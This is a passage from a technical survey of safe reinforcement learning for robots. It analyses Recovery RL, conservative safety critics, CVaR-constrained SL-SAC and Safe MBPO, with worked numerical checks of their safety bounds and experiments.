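Goodall and Belardinelli instead rate each action by the risk of taking it and then following the recovery policy alone. This is enough if the agent makes the same check at every step, because it can still switch to the recovery policy at the next one. They prove that if the checks are correct and the recovery policy is safe enough from the start, the total probability of a violation stays below the sum of the thresholds used at each step. But keeping the total below 5% over 100 steps allows each action a risk of only 0.05% if the thresholds are equal, and they describe equal thresholds as typically too conservative. Recovery RL uses thresholds between 5% and 35% on a discounted risk and has no such guarantee.

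### Why two policies may do better than one

A joint objective, such as a Lagrangian one, trains the same network for both reward and safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict and leave the agent with a poor compromise. Their tuning shows that the right balance is hard to guess, since the multiplier they chose for the Lagrangian baseline ranged from 10 in a maze with camera images to 5,000 in a simple navigation task.

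Recovery RL needs no multiplier, but designers still have to choose a safety discount and a threshold, and the best values varied between tasks. In one manipulation task, though, its results were less sensitive to the threshold than the other methods' results were to their penalties.

The separation also lets designers use any standard algorithm for the task policy. The critic and the recovery policy can be treated as part of that policy's environment, where they replace dangerous actions with other ones. If both stay fixed after pre-training, the task policy is learning in an ordinary Markov decision process and the usual theory applies. In practice both keep learning, so the environment keeps changing, and Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder to analyse.

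One drawback of this arrangement is that the task policy's objective does not train it to be safe on its own. Removing the critic and the recovery policy after training could let the task policy take the actions they used to block.

### Recording the action that the task policy proposed

Suppose a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. The task policy proposes moving straight in, the critic rejects this action, and the recovery policy backs the gripper away. The agent must then choose which of the two actions to record in the task policy's replay buffer.

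Recording the recovery policy's action would teach the task policy only about backing away. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and approaching from the side takes 10 steps, for a total of −10. The network estimates a value of −6 for going straight in, because that worked elsewhere. No recorded transition from this position would correct the estimate, so the task policy would keep proposing the same blocked move.

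Recovery RL relabels the transition, storing the proposed action with the state and reward that followed. If backing away and returning takes 3 steps, the agent learns that going straight in is worth −13 and the side approach −10, so it switches to the side approach. The safety critic and recovery policy learn from a separate buffer that holds the executed action, because they must learn its effects in the real environment. When Thananjeyan and colleagues turned relabelling off, the agent rarely completed the task.

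The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives seemingly opposite advice, that with a safety filter the critic should learn from the executed action and not only from the proposed one. Records of executed actions accurately describe the original environment, while records of proposed actions accurately describe the environment with the filter in place. Shithil and Liu store executed actions for their task policy, and it still learned to plug in a USB connector with the help of 50 successful demonstrations. They report that early in training the robot could switch back and forth repeatedly, because the task policy kept proposing actions that the filter rejected. This switching, which relabelling is meant to prevent, became less frequent as their policy improved.

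Goodall and Belardinelli doubt that relabelling solves the problem. They argue that the task policy can get stuck on dangerous but rewarding actions if the filter lets some through early on. They propose recording the executed action and separately assigning every rejected action a value of zero. Their proof requires that rewards are never negative, so that zero is the lowest possible value. In Recovery RL's navigation tasks, the reward is minus the distance to the goal, so zero would be the highest possible value and designers would have to change the rewards first.

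Whether relabelling is suitable also depends on the learning algorithm. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, accept it for algorithms that learn a Q-function from stored transitions, such as soft actor-critic, but argue that it biases proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which assumes that the current policy produced all of its data. They leave the recovery steps out of the policy's gradient instead. In a simulation of a four-legged "ant" whose recovery policy failed in 8.7% of interventions, their method reached the target reward in all ten runs, while a PPO version of Recovery RL's relabelling never did. But much of that advantage came from another component, which trains the main policy to imitate successful recoveries. The PPO version of relabelling also had no safety critic, so the result is weak evidence about Recovery RL as a whole.

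### Two kinds of recovery policy

The simpler recovery policy is a network that outputs one action for each state. Training adjusts its weights by gradient descent to minimise the critic's risk estimate for that action. Unlike the task policy, it gets no bonus for randomness, because an agent close to an accident should not explore.

The other recovery policy plans with a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state. It looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk over the next $H$ steps:

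$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{H} Q(\hat{s}_{t+i},\, a_{t+i})\right]$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is a predicted state, and $H$ is between 5 and 15. The planner samples 400 action sequences, keeps the 40 best, samples new ones around them, and repeats this for five rounds. The robot then carries out only the first action and plans again from the resulting state. The model is an ensemble of five networks for most tasks. When a task uses camera images, the model predicts a compressed version of the image.

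Both versions did well in navigation, but planning did much better at extracting the red block. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning is less sensitive to errors in the critic. This is plausible, because gradient descent searches for the single action with the lowest estimated risk, and the critic may be underestimating that action's risk. A planner adds up the critic's estimates over several predicted states, so one underestimate matters less if the critic rates the later states as dangerous.

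The published settings suggest another possible reason. For the basic extraction task, the gradient-based version used a discount of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25, so it would reject an action leading to certain failure up to 4 steps ahead. The planning version used 0.85 and 0.35, which extends this to 6 steps. With a moving obstacle added, the figures were 6 and 8 steps. In both cases the planner had two more steps to steer the gripper away from failure.

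A learned recovery policy can work better than a planner. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a recovery policy on demonstrations of a robot escaping from near-failures. Replacing it with a planner increased failures in all four of their simulated tasks, and more than doubled them in one where the robot had to kick a ball without letting it roll out of bounds. Their policy was trained on examples of good recoveries, whereas Recovery RL's gradient-based policy learned only from the critic. A planner may therefore be the better choice when the critic is unreliable and nobody can demonstrate how to recover.

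### Causing violations on purpose

SQRL's critic learns from failures that happen while the agent practises an easier task. Recovery RL starts from offline data, which is recorded before the agent begins to learn in the environment. These transitions are collected under human supervision or with a simple controller, and they deliberately include violations to show the different ways things can go wrong. They don't have to show the task being done well, or at all.

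For navigation, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected data by placing the agent at random positions and steering it into the nearest obstacle. For block extraction, they used a simple controller to move the gripper towards the red block, and added random noise near the block to make the gripper more likely to knock something over. They trained both the critic and the recovery policy on these data before the task policy took any actions.

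| Task | Offline transitions | Transitions with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze with camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Object extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object extraction, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

These numbers limit where the method makes sense. Researchers can steer a robot arm gently into a plastic obstacle hundreds of times, but they can't collect data by driving a car into pedestrians. Someone also has to label the violations.

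The data must also come from the environment in which the agent will learn, because a worn joint or a weak battery can change which movements end in a fall. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), which shares several authors with Recovery RL, trains the critic on recordings from several versions of an environment so that a few updates can adapt it to a new one. The method needs 10 to 100 times less data from the new environment than from each earlier one, and it cut violations there by up to half. Luo and colleagues also observe that data full of violations make the critic pessimistic at first. They consider this an advantage because the agent starts out cautious and the critic becomes less pessimistic as it is updated with data from the new policy.

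### Successes per violation

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on the six simulated tasks in the table, with ten random seeds each, and on a surgical robot, with three runs per method. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. In every task, a violation ended the episode.

The paper compares Recovery RL in simulation with soft actor-critic without safety measures and with five safe methods, including SQRL, a fixed penalty on violations and a Lagrangian method. Every method with a safety critic used the same critic design and offline data. The comparison therefore mostly tests how each method uses its critic, although the other methods used a discount and threshold tuned for Recovery RL.

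They measured performance by dividing successes by violations, adding 1 to each count so that they never divided by zero:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1 + \text{successes}}{1 + \text{violations}}$$

Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot. The robot result is weaker evidence because it comes from three runs and compares Recovery RL with only the Lagrangian method and the unprotected agent.

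The ratio is very sensitive when violations are rare. A single violation halves the score of an agent with 100 successes, from 101 to 50.5. A 20-fold advantage could mean no violations against 19, or 10 against 219, which are very different results when violations are catastrophic. The score also leaves out violations in the offline data. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods that share those data, but it favours them all over the fixed penalty, which used no offline data.

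The separate counts are more informative. Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every simulated task, and it succeeded at least about as often as the next best method on all of them except extracting the block with the moving obstacle. The other methods often completed a similar number of tasks but with many more violations. On object extraction, however, only the planning version had a clear advantage. Splitting control between two policies was not enough without an effective recovery policy.

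### What the agent needs to know beforehand

Thananjeyan and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time on the object extraction task. Performance fell sharply without pre-training for the critic and the recovery policy, but much less when they kept the pre-training and stopped updating the two components afterwards. This makes sense because an agent that avoids violations collects few new examples of them, so it has to learn about danger mostly from the offline data.

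Li and colleagues go further and freeze both components after pre-training, because online learning provides too few failures to improve the recovery policy. On a real robot arm, their method had 73.1% fewer failures than the same learning algorithm without failure avoidance. Preparing the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes of remote control per task.

The agent may not need much offline data. Recovery RL still performed well at object extraction when the offline data was cut from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, and became significantly worse only below 1,000. If the smaller set had the same proportion of violations as the full one, it contained only about 18 transitions with a violation. This is encouraging for robots that are expensive to crash, but it comes from a single simulated task in which the ways to fail were fairly similar. Luo and colleagues' method needed much more data for a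 simulated running robot with a disabled joint. It worked with 10,000 transitions from the new environment but got worse with 5,000.

### Violations that the critic saw coming

The recovery policy was already in control for 95% to 98% of violations in object extraction and 83% to 86% in the maze, depending on the kind of recovery policy. In these cases the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the agent could call a human instead when recovery is hard to learn.

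That would help only if the warning came early enough, since a human driver would do no better with a car that can no longer stop. A late handover counts in these figures as a failure of the recovery policy, even if no action could have helped by then. With the settings for object extraction, the agent may have only 4 to 6 steps between the first warning and a certain failure, probably too few for a person to understand the situation and take over.

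On the surgical robot, by contrast, the recovery policy was not active during any of the violations, so the critic had missed every one. Even a perfect recovery policy or an attentive human on call would not have prevented them. The planning version had a similar problem with the moving obstacle, where only 27% of violations happened during recovery.

Better critics can reduce this kind of failure. Li and colleagues replaced Recovery RL's critic with a learned model that predicts the next few steps and the violations in them. When they put the original type of critic back, failures rose by 14% to 92% in their four simulated tasks. With the same recovery policy, Shithil and Liu's uncertainty-aware critic led to 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events during training than an SQRL-style critic.

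### Judging a whole manoeuvre

Recovery RL checks one action at a time. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, check whole manoeuvres, which the field calls options. In their simulated city, an option is to drive to the next junction in a given direction. Their critic estimates the probability that the agent will complete the option safely:

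$$P(\text{safe}|s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\big(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe}|s',o)\big)\big]$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option $o$ ends on reaching the state $s'$. If it ends there, only the safety of the current step counts. Otherwise, the equation multiplies the current step's safety by the probability of completing the rest of the option safely. Every option ends within a fixed number of steps, so the equation has a unique solution without a safety discount, and the critic doesn't give less weight to a danger because it is several steps ahead. The estimate also doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between options, so data from any policy for choosing options can train the critic.

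In this method, the agent multiplies its preference for each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results into probabilities, without using a recovery policy. If its preferences for two options are equal and their safety estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, it picks the safer one 90% of the time.

Ascari and colleagues tested this with ten seeds on a large map with a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians on the shortest route. With a pre-trained critic, the agent had almost no violations while learning the task. When it learned the critic at the same time, it still had 87% fewer violations than an agent choosing between the same options without protection, and 83% fewer than a Lagrangian version. Those two were the only baselines that reliably reached the goal.

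On a smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last movement, which made late braking risky. Compared with a filter that checks only the next step, the option-level critic reduced violations by 98% with pre-training and by 75% without it. As in Recovery RL, the agent was safest when it had learned about the dangers before starting the task.

The experiments were fairly easy for the critic because the designers supplied the options, correct safety rules and noise-free sensors, so the agent never had to work out what counted as unsafe. The critic also assesses risk only up to the end of the current option. It would rate a drive to a junction as safe even if every road out of that junction were dangerous, whereas Recovery RL's critic could in principle detect that danger.

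## Conservative safety critics: overestimating risk on purpose

SQRL and Recovery RL both fail when the critic underestimates a danger, as it did in every violation on Recovery RL's surgical robot. A critic that has seen few failures can easily rate an untried action as safe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore train the critic to overestimate risk. Their method, conservative safety critics (CSC), adapts conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues developed for ordinary rewards in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

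### Why untried actions can look safe

Kumar and colleagues study agents that learn entirely from recorded data. To compute the target in the Bellman equation, such an agent needs the value of the next action, which it picks with its current policy. But its value network has trained only on the recorded actions, so its estimates for other actions are little better than guesses. Some of these guesses are too high, and the policy drifts towards those actions because training pushes it towards high values. An agent that can act in the real environment corrects the mistake by trying the action and seeing what happens.

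When a safety critic underestimates an action's risk, the robot may try the action and crash. Searching for the safest action makes this problem worse because it favours actions whose risk the critic has underestimated. Suppose a robot samples 100 actions that each have a true risk of 0.1, and the critic's errors are independent, zero-mean and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 0.025, a quarter of the true risk.

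### Reversing a sign

Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of actions the current policy favours and raises the values of recorded actions. The result is an underestimate of future reward, which is the cautious direction for rewards. For risk the cautious direction is upwards, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the term's sign. Their critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

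Here $D$ is the replay buffer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra term. The Bellman target $y$ is 1 if the step ended in failure. Otherwise it is the safety discount $g$ times the estimate for the next state and action.

The first expectation has a minus sign, so minimising the loss raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would take in the recorded states. The second expectation lowers the estimated risk of actions the agent actually took there. The squared error pulls each estimate towards its Bellman target, which stops the other two terms from driving the estimates ever further apart.

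If we replace the network with a table, we can calculate where these forces balance. Let $\beta(a|s)$ be the share of action $a$ among the recorded actions in state $s$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose a robot stepped forward in 90% of the recorded cases and jumped in 10%, but jumps half the time under its current policy. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimated risk rises by 0.4 for jumping and falls by 0.04 for stepping, an average increase of 0.18 under the current policy. As intended, the estimate rises for the action with little data.

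But the critic has also become slightly too optimistic about stepping. Kumar and colleagues prove that their loss bounds the policy's average value and state that it does not bound the value of each action. They also give a version without the second expectation, which bounds every action's value but is more pessimistic. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the version that bounds only the average, even though their agent uses the critic to check individual actions. The proofs also assume that every action appears in the data at least occasionally, so strictly they cover rare actions but not untried ones.

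The overestimate shrinks as the policy comes to resemble the recorded behaviour. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) expresses the gap in the original method as a measure of the difference between the two policies, which is zero when they coincide. This matters for CSC, which deliberately keeps policy changes small. With its published settings, the difference between one policy and the next raises the average estimate by only about 0.01 per step. The total can be larger because the errors add up over future steps and the buffer may hold data from much older policies.

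### A threshold that moves with the failure rate

In each round of CSC training, the agent runs several episodes and then updates the critic, the policy and a Lagrange multiplier. To act, it samples an action from its policy and executes it only if the critic's risk estimate is no higher than the threshold. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk.

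SQRL's threshold is fixed, whereas CSC's depends on the failure rate in the previous round:

$$\varepsilon = (1-g)\,(d - \hat{J}_c)$$

Here $d$ is the failure rate the designers allow and $\hat{J}_c$ is the rate the agent last measured. With $g = 0.99$, $d = 0.10$ and $\hat{J}_c = 0.05$, the threshold is $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$.

The formula comes from a limit on the total risk a new policy may add. A discount of 0.99 covers roughly 100 steps, so if each action adds at most 0.0005 to the risk under the old policy, the total added risk is at most 0.05. The failure rate then rises from 0.05 to at most 0.10, the allowed limit. However, the agent applies the threshold to an action's whole risk, not the risk it adds. A policy that fails at a constant rate in 5% of 500-step episodes has a discounted risk of about 0.01 at every step, which is 20 times the threshold. An exact critic would therefore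 reject every action this policy takes, although the policy fails half as often as the designers allow.

The threshold turns negative once failures exceed the allowance. No true risk is below zero, so an accurate critic then rejects every action and the agent always takes the least risky of its 100 samples. The threshold is also zero in the first round, because the algorithm initially sets the measured failure rate equal to the allowance. Much of CSC's caution therefore probably comes from this fallback to the least risky sample. In one description in the paper, the agent chooses the lowest-risk action among those that pass, so the threshold would hardly matter.

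Each policy update must keep the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below $\delta$, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues set to 0.01. If an update exceeds this limit, the algorithm tries shrinking it up to 20 times and, if that doesn't work, keeps the old policy. The predicted failure rate must also stay below $d$, and the Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit. The algorithm predicts the failure rate by adding the critic's estimate of the cost advantage to the measured rate. The cost advantage is how much riskier an action is than the old policy's average action in the same state. Because the critic overestimates this advantage, the penalty should discourage the policy from moving towards unfamiliar actions.

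### Testing the bound with numbers

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability,

$$P_{\text{new}} \;\le\; d + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-g} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\; g\, A_{\max}}{(1-g)^2}$$

The bound starts from the allowed rate $d$ and adds $\zeta$, the error in measuring the failure rate from a limited number of samples. It then subtracts a term for $\Delta$, the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage. The last term accounts for the change in policy, since a new policy reaches new states where the old measurements no longer apply. $A_{\max}$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state.

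The last term is enormous for realistic settings:

| Discount $g$ | Policy-change limit $\delta$ | Largest cost advantage $A_{\max}$ | Last term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 | 2,800 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 140 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The first two rows use the paper's own discount and policy-change limit. Nobody can calculate $A_{\max}$ before the update, so the paper uses a worst case of 2. Even if $A_{\max}$ were only 0.1, the last term would be about 140, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.01 at the same discount would require a policy-change limit of about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, which would make learning impractically slow. The last row uses SQRL's default discount. The bound could then be informative, but it would cover only about three steps.

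Under the paper's condition, bringing the bound below $d$ with these settings takes an overestimate $\Delta$ of about 28 to offset the last term. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the critic's output at 1, so an overestimate that large is impossible. Even with $A_{\max} = 0.1$, the required overestimate is 1.4 and the cap allows at most 1.1. They also point out that a critic that overestimated risk too much would reject every action, so without the limit of 100 samples the agent would never act.

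The theorem and the algorithm differ in two more ways. The proof relies on a result about discounted costs, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues interpret the bound as the plain probability of failing in an episode. With a discount of 0.99, a failure on the last step of a 500-step episode counts as only 0.007 instead of 1. The proof also assumes that every executed action passed the check, but this is false whenever the agent uses its fallback. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold early in training for this reason, while the critic is still inaccurate.

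The theorem still shows which design choices help. The last term approaches zero as the permitted policy change does, so a small enough update cannot suddenly make a policy within its safety limit dangerous. The term scales with the square root of $\delta$, so halving it requires cutting $\delta$ to a quarter. Collecting more samples per round reduces the measurement error.

Another theorem bounds the total number of failures. If the designers gradually tighten the allowance, the total grows at most with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much training brings at most about twice as many failures. The proof assumes that overestimation outweighs the policy-change term, but the cap on the critic prevents this at the published settings. The bound also grows with the number of possible states and actions, which is infinite for a robot with continuous movements.

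### Five simulated tasks

The case for CSC therefore depends on its experiments. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, with a yes-or-no failure signal and episodes of 500 steps. In two tasks, a point-shaped agent or a car had to reach a goal while spending fewer than 25 steps in total in traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block across a table, without toppling it in one task and without letting it leave a marked area in the other. In the last, a four-legged robot had to walk as fast as it could without falling. Because this task was so difficult, every method started from a controller that could already stand.

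The experiments compared CSC with four baselines, using four random seeds. The first baseline was a trust-region method with no safety measures, the second was the same method with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and the third was constrained policy optimisation. The fourth, "Q-ensembles", also had a safety critic, but it judged uncertainty by the disagreement among 20 networks instead of deliberately overestimating risk.

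CSC cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe methods, and earned about as much reward or more. Constrained policy optimisation and Q-ensembles also eventually got close to zero failures, but CSC did so much earlier in training, when most of the damage happens. The comparison did not include SQRL, which appeared at about the same time.

The advantage over Q-ensembles is the best evidence that overestimation itself helps. But when Bharadhwaj and colleagues tuned $\alpha$, they found nearly the same performance at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. If overestimation provided most of the protection, a hundredfold change in its strength should matter. Perhaps even weak overestimation is enough, or perhaps much of the protection comes from small policy changes and repeated sampling.

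Stricter allowances led to fewer failures and slower learning. But even with an allowance of zero, the agent failed quite a few times, and the failure rate took about 500 episodes to fall below the specified limits. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the early failures mainly to errors in the untrained critic. No setting of $\alpha$ can eliminate these failures because, as they admit, an agent that learns about danger only from failing cannot avoid failure entirely.

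Adding 1,000 labelled transitions to the replay buffer in advance made every method fail less often on the car task, and CSC improved the most. Each label marked a transition as safe or unsafe according to whether the car was in a trap. The labels therefore carried more information than the usual signal, which marks only the step on which the car finally fails. In a separate test, the environment gave a penalty for each step in a trap, and CSC again had fewer failures than the baselines.

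### Other places to put the pessimism

Later methods are also cautious, but some do not raise the critic's estimates during training. Ju and colleagues instead take a pessimistic average over their critics, which lowers the estimated safety where the critics disagree, as they do in unfamiliar situations. Surprisingly, their safety filter also corrects actions less strongly in those situations. It allows an action to fall further short of the safety condition, presumably because uncertain critics are also a poor guide to which correction would help.

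In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) apply pessimism to the policy update instead. They argue that most earlier work deals with uncertainty in the critic and neglects uncertainty in the policy, which is greatest where the agent has little experience. Their method looks for a small change that would make the current policy worse, works out how to improve that worse policy, and applies the improvement to the original one. In a simplified analysis, this gives rare unsafe actions more influence on the update and rare safe actions less.

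This reduced total failures in standard simulated tasks and made episodes with extremely high costs less common. Pessimism in the policy mattered more than pessimism in the critic. Mani and colleagues treat rare, very costly episodes as a separate problem from high total cost.

### Constraining the worst tail

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, address those rare episodes directly. Their method, SL-SAC, estimates the whole distribution of future costs and constrains its worst part. The measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes:

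$$\text{CVaR}_q[Z] = \frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1} F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here $Z$ is the total cost and $F_Z^{-1}(\tau)$ is a quantile, the cost that a fraction $\tau$ of outcomes do not exceed. With $q = 1$ the measure is the average cost. The robot that brushes a wall once in every episode and the one that has 100 violations in one episode out of 100 both average one violation per episode. Over the worst 1% of episodes, the first still averages 1, while the second averages 100.

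Ju and colleagues average over pessimistic critics to guard against errors caused by limited training data. SL-SAC averages over the worst outcomes that a single critic predicts, which guards against random variation in outcomes. But if that critic was never trained on a certain kind of accident, its predicted tail will leave the accident out.

The cost critic learns the quantiles through an asymmetric loss. For the 90% quantile, the loss penalises an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same small amount, so about 90% of outcomes end up below the estimate. SL-SAC calculates an action's tail risk by averaging 32 quantiles drawn from the worst part of the distribution. "Langevin" refers to noise that the method adds when it trains its reward critics, to make them more varied and robust. The same noise made the cost critic unstable, so Keswani and colleagues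 train that critic without it.

SL-SAC's policy objective penalises the critic's tail estimate, but its Lagrange multiplier responds to the actual costs of recent episodes. Suppose the limit is 25 and, of ten recent episodes, eight cost 10 and two cost 60. An ordinary multiplier would fall because the average is 20, but SL-SAC's rises because the worst half averages 30. An earlier method, WCSAC, also constrains the tail, but it adjusts the multiplier using the critic's estimate, so an overoptimistic critic can keep the penalty too low. SL-SAC avoids this, but its penalty still increases only after costly episodes, and its multiplier stays fixed for the first 100,000 steps.

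The main experiments use $q = 0.5$, which is a mild setting for preventing catastrophes. When costs cannot be negative, the average of the worst half is never more than twice the overall average. A policy with no cost in 98 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 625 in the other two would still meet a limit of 25. With a smaller $q$, this policy would exceed the limit, but CVaR would be harder to estimate. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR is at most the typical error in the quantiles divided by $\sqrt{q}$, so the bound is 1.4 times the quantile error for the worst half and 10 times for the worst 1%.

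The measure also adds little when the first violation ends the episode, as it does in CSC's tasks. The cost is then always 0 or 1, so with $q = 0.5$ the worst-half average is twice the probability of failure, up to a maximum of 1. Constraining it is equivalent to halving the allowed failure rate. Tail measures are useful mainly when one episode can contain many violations, or violations of very different severity.

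Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC on ten simulated tasks in which robots had to respect speed limits or avoid hazards, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. Of the six methods in the main comparison, only SL-SAC kept its average cost below the limit on every task. It had the lowest cost on seven tasks, including a tie with WCSAC at zero, and the highest reward on four. But on one navigation task, a simpler Lagrangian method earned a reward of 70 with a cost of 4, while SL-SAC earned 47 with a cost of 19.

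These figures are average costs, so they show only indirectly whether SL-SAC prevents rare disasters. In a separate comparison, lower values of $q$ reduced average costs during training without much loss of reward, while constraining the ordinary average often left costs near or above the limit. The hardest test was a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, where each collision or departure from the road added 1 to the cost and the limit was 0.1 per episode. Every method exceeded that limit, though SL-SAC had the lowest average cost.

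## Safe MBPO: penalising violations in imagined rollouts

SQRL, Recovery RL and CSC train their critics mainly on real violations. In Safe MBPO (safe model-based policy optimisation), many of the violations happen in a learned simulator instead. Thomas and colleagues built it from MBPO, an existing algorithm with no safety features, by changing the agent's reward after a violation.

### Learning from imagined experience

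*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu et al., 2019) introduced MBPO to reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. The agent trains a dynamics model on its replay buffer, uses the model to generate imagined transitions, and trains a policy on them with soft actor-critic.

The dynamics model is an ensemble of seven neural networks. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a probability distribution over the next state and the reward. The width of that distribution represents randomness in the environment. Each network trains on a different random resample of the same data, so the networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, and their disagreement represents uncertainty due to limited data. For every imagined step, the algorithm picks one of the seven at random, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the mistakes of any single network.

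Many earlier methods started their imagined rollouts at the beginning of an episode, so they had to predict 800 steps to find out what happens at step 800. MBPO starts from a random state in the replay buffer and uses the model to follow the current policy for $k$ steps. It can therefore start from a real state recorded at step 800 and predict only the steps that follow. For every real step, the algorithm generates 400 of these branched rollouts and makes 20 to 40 policy updates.

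The replay buffer therefore supplies both the training data, which determine where the model is accurate, and the starting states for rollouts, as *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out. Rollouts begin where the model has data, but may drift further from those data the longer they run.

MBPO learned much faster than model-free methods. On a simulated four-legged "ant", it did as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million.

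### Why long rollouts go wrong

Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors compound. Suppose the model adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ at every step, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps the error is at most

$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of growth. If $\epsilon$ is 1 centimetre and $L = 1.1$, the predicted position is off by at most 16 centimetres after 10 steps. After 100 steps the bound is more than a kilometre, so the prediction may be worthless. If $L = 0.9$, the error never exceeds 10 centimetres.

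In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) saw the same contrast when they trained models on artificial systems whose stability they could adjust. The error soon levelled off in stable systems but grew too fast to plot in unstable ones. This is a problem for legged robots, because a small change in how far a robot leans can grow until it determines whether the robot stands or falls. Long predictions are therefore probably least reliable where the agent most needs a warning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists compounding error as a challenge, and describes it as especially acute in tasks with a lot of physical contact, where the dynamics change abruptly.

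Janner and colleagues tested different rollout lengths on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

They also tried to derive the best length mathematically. Their first bound on the gap between predicted and real returns says very little at ordinary settings. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1 and a model error of only 0.01, it allows a gap of 198, although no return can exceed 100. A second bound, taken literally, recommends not using the model at all. They got a usable answer only by measuring how well the model's predictions held up as the policy changed. Simplified, the bound they arrived at is

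$$\text{gap} \;\le\; 2\,r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ is how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error under the new policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Longer rollouts contain more of the new policy's behaviour, which shrinks the left-hand term, but they also accumulate model error. Adding a step helps as long as $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$. If the policy has changed by 0.1 and the model error is 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If the policy change is the same but the model error is above 0.1, the best length is zero.

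A policy can also learn to exploit the model's errors by favouring risky actions that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. Janner and colleagues found little sign of this with short rollouts. Predicted and real returns were closely correlated on the hopper, and across their tasks the predictions tended to be too low. But these are average returns, and a rare fall that the model failed to predict would barely affect them.

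Short rollouts give up much of a model's ability to anticipate the future, as Lambert and colleagues point out. This is a serious drawback for safety, because an imagined rollout that stops one step before a collision contains no violation. Eisele and colleagues trust predictions only while the ensemble's uncertainty stays below a threshold, so the usable rollout length depends on the situation. Thomas and colleagues instead assume that a fairly short fixed length is enough.

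### Making a violation last for ever

Safe MBPO relies on the assumption that a violation is at most $H^*$ steps away from any irrecoverable state. If $H^*$ is small and the model is accurate over that many steps, a short rollout can predict the violation, but the agent also needs an incentive to avoid it.

In most simulated tasks, a violation ends the episode and the agent receives no further reward, so falling over can give a higher return than continuing. For example, if a clumsy robot's energy penalty exceeds its reward for moving by 1 at each step, its return at $\gamma = 0.99$ is −100 if it continues for ever and about 0 if it falls over immediately.

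Safe MBPO makes unsafe states absorbing. Once the agent enters one it stays there, and it receives a reward of $-C$ at every step for ever:

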